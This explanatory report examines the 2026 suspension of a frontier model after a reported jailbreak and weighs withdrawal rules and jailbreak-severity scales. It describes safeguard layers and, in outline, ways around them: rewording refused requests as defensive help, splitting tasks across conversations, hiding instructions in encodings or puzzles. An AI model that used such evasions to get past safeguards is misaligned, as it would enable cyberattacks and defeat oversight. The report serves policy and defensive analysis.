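# When to withdraw a deployed frontier AI model: demonstrated jailbreaks versus measured misuse

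## Jailbreaks, safeguards and what withdrawing a model means

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems available, usually a large language model that answers written requests, writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to these models to the public. Some of the models' abilities are as useful to criminals as to engineers. For example, a model that finds flaws in a company's software so the company can repair them will find the same flaws for an intruder. Developers therefore release their strongest models with safeguards, which are any measures that stop or detect misuse.

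A jailbreak (or bypass) is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and researchers keep finding new ones. When somebody reports a jailbreak, the developer can repair the safeguard, restrict who may use the model, or withdraw the model, which means ending access for all or most users. A government may also order a withdrawal. The choice became public in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how a US government order, prompted by a reported jailbreak, led the company to suspend its new model Claude Fable 5 for every user.

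### The layers of protection

Fable 5 is a useful example because Anthropic has published a fair amount about the safeguards around it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine a model's behaviour) as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Fable 5 has more safeguards than Mythos 5.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. This layer is weak because the model can judge a request only by the text it receives. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that extra wording around a forbidden request can trick a model into answering, and that this was trivial in the early days of chatbots. Refusal training also copes badly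 with false claims about who is asking, because a security tester with a client's permission and an attacker without it may type the same request. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, a later version, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. When a classifier in Fable 5 is triggered, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the large-scale harvesting of a model's answers to train a competing one). They miss some dangerous requests, occasionally because a user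 has worked out how to fool them, and they block some harmless ones.

Monitoring is meant to find misuse after the fact, including patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. By the time an analyst notices a pattern, the model has already given its answers, so monitoring can cut a campaign short, but the attacker keeps what they have already learned.

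Access controls determine who can use each version of a model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day that Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Vetting users avoids having to guess strangers' intentions, but it is hard to do at the scale of a public product. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. A vetted user can also turn out to be careless or dishonest.

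Security engineers call combining several imperfect layers of protection "defence in depth". It works to the extent that the layers fail on different requests. If the same wording defeats both the refusal training and the classifier, the classifier adds little. The *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, called the state of these protections "nascent" and described their known limitations alongside the methods.

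### The safety margin and three kinds of jailbreak

Deciding what a classifier should block is harder in cybersecurity than in most fields because much of the work is dual use, meaning that both attackers and defenders do it. In a later post on Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to do |
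|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
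| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that a classifier is deliberately set to block so that fewer harmful ones get through. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Blocked requests from the low-risk category, together with some benign ones, make up most of the safety margin.

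A larger margin blocks more harmless requests. In a simplified picture, the classifier gives each request a danger score and blocks everything above a cutoff. The scores are imperfect, so some harmful requests score lower than some harmless ones. Lowering the cutoff to widen the margin catches more of the harmful requests, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between the old cutoff and the new one, and harmless requests are far more common. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. The original cutoff blocks 90 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, while a lower cutoff blocks 99 and 6,000. The lower cutoff therefore catches nine more harmful requests and blocks 5,000 more harmless ones. A better classifier would reduce the overlap in scores, but the tradeoff is unavoidable for any given classifier. Anthropic made the margin for Fable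 5 much larger than in any earlier launch and said that it expected users to find the result frustrating.

The company can also use the margin to sort jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets the user past the classifier but only into the margin, where behaviour is probably harmless (or, on Anthropic's account, sometimes into ambiguous territory just beyond it). A narrow jailbreak unblocks one harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, so an attacker doesn't need a new jailbreak for each task.

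When a developer widens the margin, its classifier blocks more harmless behaviour, so there are more minor jailbreaks to find. The number of reported bypasses can therefore rise because a developer has become more cautious. But the developer also decides where the margin lies, and when its model is under scrutiny, it has an interest in placing a reported jailbreak inside that margin. In the Fable 5 case, the company and the US administration described the same bypass in very different terms. CNAS, writing while the model was still offline, called the exact severity of the bypass contested.

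"Universal" also has stricter and looser definitions. The launch announcement for Fable 5 defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user work with the model as if its safeguards were not there. Three weeks later, the same company defined it as a prompt that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors", which is easier to satisfy. A prompt that unblocked all of offensive hacking but nothing in biology would meet the later definition and arguably fail the earlier one. CNAS counts a jailbreak as universal if the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. A claim that testers have found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition they used. The class-of-behaviours definition is the most useful for decisions about withdrawal, because a jailbreak that covers one dangerous field completely is already serious.

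A narrow jailbreak can still be severe. Anthropic typically rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. But its draft severity scale allows a higher rating when a single output is harmful enough, such as one that reveals a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The main consideration in such cases is capability gain, which is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools and models already available.

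### Why developers expect some bypasses

Before anyone had reported a bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards might be broken. The launch announcement of 9 June 2026 called it "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks", and the system card of the same day described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. These statements carry some weight because Anthropic made them when admitting weaknesses was against its commercial interest, before the suspension gave it an obvious reason to argue that perfection is an unfair standard.

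The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, according to the think tank CNAS. CNAS says the problem arises because a model or classifier infers the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests from a finite set of examples. More and better examples make the boundary more accurate, but it remains an approximation, and an attacker can search for the places where it is wrong.

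There is also a theoretical argument that no filter, however well trained, can always judge a request correctly. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem rules out any general procedure that can tell from a program's description whether its behaviour has a given property, such as acting as malware. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which every program has or none has. *LLM Censorship* acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but cites the long history of virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

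Their next argument, which holds for texts of limited length, concerns hidden meaning. If a filter has to judge a model's answers by what they mean, then an encrypted version of a forbidden answer is also forbidden, provided that the reader can decrypt it. But the filter has no way to determine which codes the reader knows, and any innocent-looking text stands for a forbidden one under some code. A filter that applied the rule consistently would therefore have to block everything or allow everything.

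The proof assumes a model that can carry out the encoding faithfully, which the models of 2023 often could not do unaided. The strict version of the result applies only to filters that look at the answer alone, not to those that read the request and the answer together. The paper also does not cover methods that inspect a model's internal activity, which developers have since added to their defences.

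Splitting a task gets around some of those limits. A harmful task can consist of parts that are each harmless, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time will miss the harm if a user asks for the parts in separate conversations. The method helps the least knowledgeable users least, because a user must already know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring, which do not depend on judging a single text.

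A later paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion using cryptography. It proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. An instruction can be hidden in a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computation to solve, which the model has time to do but a significantly faster filter does not. The assumption about speed is realistic, because filters normally use much less computation than the models they guard; otherwise they would add too much to the cost of every answer. The models in the proof are less realistic, and the paper calls their behaviour contrived. The theorem does not show that any commercial model is one of them. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), which derives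 limits for one class of defences against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, explicitly warns against reading such results as proof that defence is futile.

That warning seems right. The proofs establish that bypasses exist under certain conditions, but not how much money, time or expert effort it takes to find one. They don't distinguish a bypass that takes a skilled team six months to find from one that a teenager could find in an hour. Accordingly, Anthropic's stated goal for Fable 5 was only to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that the company could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

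### Release, withdrawal and published weights

The decisions to release a model and to withdraw it rest on different evidence. Before release, most large developers follow a written framework. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that these frameworks set capability thresholds. A model that crosses one and could enable serious harm without protection needs additional safeguards before deployment. Anthropic followed this pattern in April 2026, when it gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of defenders. In June it judged its new safeguards robust enough to offer comparable capabilities to everyone.

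Before release, the evidence comes from tests, and nobody depends on the model yet. By the time a developer considers withdrawal, customers have built their work around the model, and the developer has records of how people use it. The developer also allowed for some bypasses when it decided to release the model, so anyone reviewing a new one needs to ask whether it is worse than the developer assumed. CNAS lists patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly and limiting access to users with a verified identity as alternatives to withdrawal, with ending public access as the last step.

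All of these options require a hosted model, one that runs on servers controlled by the developer or its cloud partners. Users send requests and receive answers but never have a copy of the model. The developer can replace a classifier overnight, close an account or shut the model off. Fable 5 is hosted, which is why Anthropic could suspend it for everyone and later restore it with a new classifier.

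Some developers publish a model's weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer's classifiers, monitoring and access controls protect only the copies it hosts. Downloaded copies do keep their refusal training, which is why Zico Kolter, co-founder of the AI safety company Gray Swan, stressed the importance of "reasonable alignment built in" for such models, as quoted in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan's tests found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. A developer can stop distributing the weights but cannot delete the copies others have made, so it cannot fully withdraw the model after release.

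A competitor can use distillation to transfer part of a hosted model's ability to a new model, and withdrawing the original does not affect the new one. One reason Anthropic gave for blocking distillation was the risk that others would release such models without proper safeguards.

### Two rules for withdrawing a model

There are two competing policies for withdrawing hosted models. Under a demonstrated-bypass trigger, the developer or a government withdraws a model once someone shows, in a way others can reproduce, that its safeguards can be bypassed. A strict version would count any jailbreak. A looser one would count only universal jailbreaks, or would give the developer a fixed time to repair the fault before the model is withdrawn.

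Under a measured-misuse threshold, a model stays available until measured misuse, or the harm expected from it, passes a set level. One possible measure is the misuse rate, which is the share of a deployed model's use that is harmful, estimated from monitoring or sampling. Another is expected harm, which is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its size, summed over all outcomes.

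The misuse rate and expected harm can rank the same risks differently. Over a year, a hypothetical model might have a 50% chance of enabling $2 million of fraud and a 1-in-1,000 chance of enabling a $10 billion attack on infrastructure. The fraud adds $1 million to expected harm and the attack adds $10 million, but in most years the attack would not happen and so would not affect the misuse rate. Whoever sets a threshold has to choose which of the two measures it limits, and at what level.

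## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

When the US government acted against Fable 5, neither officials nor AI developers had an agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. Officials and Anthropic argued about it over about a day, and most accounts of their calls come from unnamed sources.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same underlying model. Both had been through weeks of red-teaming, or authorised attempts to test a model's safeguards by defeating them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. But the UK institute found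 a partial jailbreak for single questions about software vulnerabilities within a few hours, according to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 during launch week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon's researchers found a bypass, and the company promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's.

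That account comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon, and other accounts differ. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. The Financial Times reported that Jassy had discussed only broader AI concerns, according to *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

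On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without saying what it was. Anthropic kept the models available.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its report, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, wherever they lived, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason for the restrictions. He relied on export-control law, but lawyers dispute whether it applies to a hosted AI model.

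The order's terms allowed American users to keep their access, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time and the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., a little over three days after launch. The government apparently wanted this result. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. It is therefore fair to treat the order as a withdrawal order, even though Lutnick wrote it as a licensing requirement.

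### What the bypass produced

Most public information about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the report.

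By her account, the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but responded to a differently worded request for defensive help. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether a repair works.

The reworded request was a jailbreak, if perhaps a minor one, because it revealed much of what Fable 5's refusal of the direct request was meant to withhold. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, but goes too far in saying that it was no bypass at all. As Kahn (2026) pointed out in Fortune, the model had to find the flaws before it could repair them, so an attacker could use the same process to locate them. Kahn also noted that the bypass did not unlock Mythos's alarming ability to find several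 flaws and chain them into an attack without human help.

On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This code may be what Moussouris describes as test scripts, since a script that checks a repair often has to trigger the flaw.

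Anthropic says that the jailbreaks reported so far, including this one, reached only into the safety margin or ambiguous territory near it. This is plausible for the list of vulnerabilities but harder to accept for the exploit code, because Anthropic itself classes writing exploit code as high-risk.

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

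If these results are right, what Amazon demonstrated added almost no capability. But the results are Anthropic's own, and The Next Web said it could not independently verify the comparison with GPT-5.5. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that opposed the export controls and said other models could do this kind of review. The letter is informed opinion about AI models in general but weak evidence about the report, because Moussouris says her colleagues signed the letter without having read the report.

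The retests were also limited to the flaws in Amazon's report, which were easy enough for much weaker systems to find. They could not show what Fable 5 would have done under the same bypass on harder code, where its advantage over those systems would matter. Mowshowitz, who thinks the bypass was worthless to attackers, proposed a test to settle this. Testers would take real, unrepaired software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, they would try to exploit it using Fable 5 and the reported technique, then compare the result with attempts using the other two models. Anthropic said the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report.

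### The repair and the return

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. The first round of talks went badly, and Herrera and Nolan report that the two sides had reached an impasse by Tuesday, with the controls still in place.

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The letter lifted the licence requirement for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,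 2026). Restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned before Fable 5. This order makes sense if the main protection for Mythos 5 is control over who can use it. Its users already had permission to do the cybersecurity work that Fable 5 blocks, so a way around Fable 5's classifiers was of little use to them. By the same reasoning, the jailbreak alone was a poor reason to cut off Mythos 5, as Mowshowitz argued at the time.

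Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks others.

The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not quantify the increase in its announcement. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong that it couldn't be fixed, at least for the wording that Amazon tested, but right that a fix would make the model less useful to legitimate users.

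The government's testers came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, and from the National Security Agency (NSA). According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the NSA judged those changes insufficient, and the company made more. Agency heads then approved the result one by one.

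Anthropic describes CAISI's verdict more favorably, saying that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are compatible, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have a hole that testers want closed. But Anthropic reported the praise and an unnamed official reported the criticism, so neither account is a substitute for CAISI's own findings.

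The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Lutnick confirmed this on X. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days offline. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, to assign technical staff to work alongside government testers, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

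### What the two sides say happened

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's lead adviser on AI, made the government's version public in a post on X on 13 June. According to *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix it or take the model down, and "reluctantly" imposed export controls when Amodei refused. Sacks denied that the decision was related to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

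Sacks gave this account under his own name, which few others in the affair did. But he said it was what he believed to be true after talking with people inside and outside government, so his account of the crucial calls may be secondhand.

His claim that Anthropic declined to take the model down is well supported. Officials told Axios so, and Fable 5 stayed online until after the letter arrived. His claim that Anthropic also refused to repair the flaw has less clear support. Anthropic's source says the government demanded removal within 90 minutes, while Herrera and Nolan describe a demand to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. The repair that satisfied officials took more than two weeks, so if Anthropic had only 90 minutes, it could not practically have chosen that option. It could still have paused access while it worked on a repair. A source familiar with the government's thinking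 told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to "fix or pause access", there would have been no order.

Part of the disagreement may come from Anthropic's argument on those calls that the bypass was simple, that other models could do the same and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Because a company that sees no flaw has little reason to offer a repair, the officials listening could easily have taken this argument as a refusal to make one.

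On 12 June, Anthropic said that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence of a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. In the same statement, it said that it had reviewed a report which it believed to be the basis for the order. Both can be true, because Amazon had contacted Anthropic directly. Anthropic could fairly object that officials had not put their case in writing, but it understood the bypass well enough to argue that it was harmless.

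How much the government knew independently is less clear. The US official quoted by Axios in July said that the government ran its own tests once the problem became apparent, but did not say whether it finished them before the order went out. Lutnick's letter came about a day after Amazon's warning, which left little time for testing. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of releasing the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review, which he said the law did not require. S&P Global's account of the hearing does not include any findings from the evaluation.

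The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti attributed this to one unnamed person and wrote that it was unclear which group was involved, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. Some later coverage turned the suspicion into a claim that a Chinese group had used Amazon's jailbreak, which Albergotti did not report.

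Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls, and that the company prohibits use of its products from within China. Anthropic thus disputed the reported motive, but its reply does not rule out Chinese access. According to Mowshowitz, The Verge later traced the concern to confusion with a brief incident some weeks earlier.

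Anthropic and the administration had a separate dispute over who should have access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to the 111 that the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm at the government's request. SK Telecom, which other outlets named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to the Post, the dispute damaged trust, and the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's report gave some officials grounds for a step they already wanted to take. It would also help explain why the order covered Mythos 5.

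### The disagreement over the standard

Resolving all of these factual questions would not have settled whether Fable 5 should be withdrawn. Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but objected that "a narrow potential jailbreak" should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer.

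That conclusion follows only if the standard applies to every model, and officials said it did not. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government first. On this view, a bypass matters because of the capabilities it unlocks. Sacks similarly wrote that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious. This threshold would exempt most existing models, but not the next generation from any leading developer. By early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company held daily technical talks about its release.

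Mowshowitz gives the most persuasive version of the officials' reasoning, although he rejects it in this case. He compares the jailbreak to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers. The keeper should still worry that it got out. Anthropic's retests showed that the damage in Amazon's demonstration was trivial, which does not answer this worry. But the analogy holds only if the jailbreak released the model's full abilities. A narrow jailbreak might release only abilities that anyone can already get from weaker models, and the experiment that Mowshowitz proposed would test whether it did. The dispute seems to be about principle, but part of it is a factual question that the two sides could have answered with a test.

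Neither Anthropic nor the officials based their public case on measured misuse. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a concerning jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but it argued mainly that the capability gain was small. It did not estimate how often people misused Fable 5, and after only three days of public use it had little data to offer. Officials based their argument on what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

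Mowshowitz called the government's request nonsense, but still thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down at once and argued afterwards, partly to set a precedent for when a government has a better reason to ask. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

Officials seem to have relaxed their standard before lifting the controls on the model. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts from mid-June in which the government insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Around the same time, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, without such guardrails, an "attitude fix" by Anthropic might be enough (quoted in Willison, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, even though Anthropic was still saying in that day's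 announcement that people would find more jailbreaks.

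## Confirming a reported bypass and grading its severity

Two scales for grading jailbreak severity have appeared since the withdrawal of Fable 5. Anthropic published a draft in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Both require testing before a jailbreak can be scored, and most of the room for error is in that testing.

### Reproducing the report

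Since July 2026, security researchers have been able to submit suspected cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, contrasts this with the ChatGPT bug bounty, which did not yet accept jailbreaks. Some claims are made elsewhere. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's proposal, mentions that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have broken Fable 5.

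The developer first has to reproduce the jailbreak in its own tests. One attempt is not enough, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Explained*, a Business Standard article by Kumari, relays Microsoft's point that a prompt that fails once may succeed when repeated or modified. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, a tester who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing only refusals. After 30 tries, that chance is about 4%.

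With Fable 5, the tester also has to check which model wrote the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 replies whenever a classifier blocks a request, so an apparent bypass may just be an answer that Opus 4.8 would give anyone.

The next check is whether Anthropic meant to block the behaviour. Some tricks that people call jailbreaks fall outside its cyber scale. One is getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), which Anthropic publishes anyway. The company's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover scams without malware, cheating in games or solving captchas, although separate classifiers block some activities of this kind.

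Testers find out how many kinds of request a jailbreak unblocks by keeping the technique fixed and varying the task. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, counts an attack as a universal jailbreak when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity or biology.

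A small test often can't show whether a jailbreak meets that threshold. If 16 of 20 requests succeed, the observed rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92%. With 320 successes in 400 requests, it narrows to about 76% to 84%. The requests also have to be varied, because 400 requests to find the same type of flaw would show only that the jailbreak is reliable for that one task.

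### Measuring capability gain

Capability gain is the most important factor on both scales. To measure it, testers run the same tasks on other widely available models and tools and see what the jailbroken model adds. Anthropic's list of what attackers already have includes vulnerability scanners, fuzzers (programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks), public exploit collections and similar public resources.

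Anthropic's retests of the tasks in Amazon's report were the right kind of test, but the results of such a test depend heavily on how testers set up the comparison.

Testing whether a model can do something doesn't show how often it does it. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a flaw in 90% of attempts and a weaker public model finds it in 10%. A tester who records only whether each model can find the flaw will report no gain from the jailbreak. That is nearly right for attackers who can check results automatically, for example by running an exploit to see if it works, because 20 attempts with the weaker model give them an 88% chance of at least one success.

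Other attackers can't check answers so easily, and picking the good ones out of the bad takes the expertise they wanted from the model. Anthropic therefore rates a jailbreak's capability gain lower if it produces many false positives. The same standard should apply to the comparison models. If Opus 4.8 lists the right flaw among 40 wrong ones, it hasn't matched a model that lists only the right one.

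Human help can also distort the comparison. Amazon's researchers took several manual steps to turn Fable 5's answers into working scripts, so a fair test gives every model the same help. It also doesn't tell any model where the flaw is, because being told which part of the code to read makes the task much easier.

The choice of tasks is probably the largest source of error, because tasks that every model completes cannot show a difference between models. A harder test, like the one Mowshowitz proposed for Fable 5, would try the reported technique on vulnerabilities that other models cannot find. Anthropic says a jailbreak that reliably unlocked this ability should not reach malicious actors.

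### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic developed the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with partners in its Glasswing programme. The scorer gives a jailbreak points on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing beyond existing tools (0) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
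| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability (0) | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success with a single prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential (0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full score) |

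Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain concerns hacking skill, and is highest when the output helps people who are already experts. Ease of weaponisation concerns the skill needed to prompt the model. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a week to get working, but then produces attacks no human hacker could write, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

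The scorer adds up the points and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant three, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one.

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, it is graded CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the points set a minimum level, which the scorer can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough to require a response by itself, the developer has no fix available soon, or the jailbreak could combine with other unfixed findings into something materially worse.

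Anthropic illustrated the scale with hypothetical and historical cases. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, the highest rating, and a harmless database-attack example from common tutorials is CJS-0, the lowest.

Three other cases involve Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used Java software that let attackers run almost any code on an affected system. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* cites an estimate that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. In two of the cases, a jailbroken model discovers the flaw in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool can find it, and the jailbreak gets a severe rating. In the third, a present-day model does the same, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

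### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

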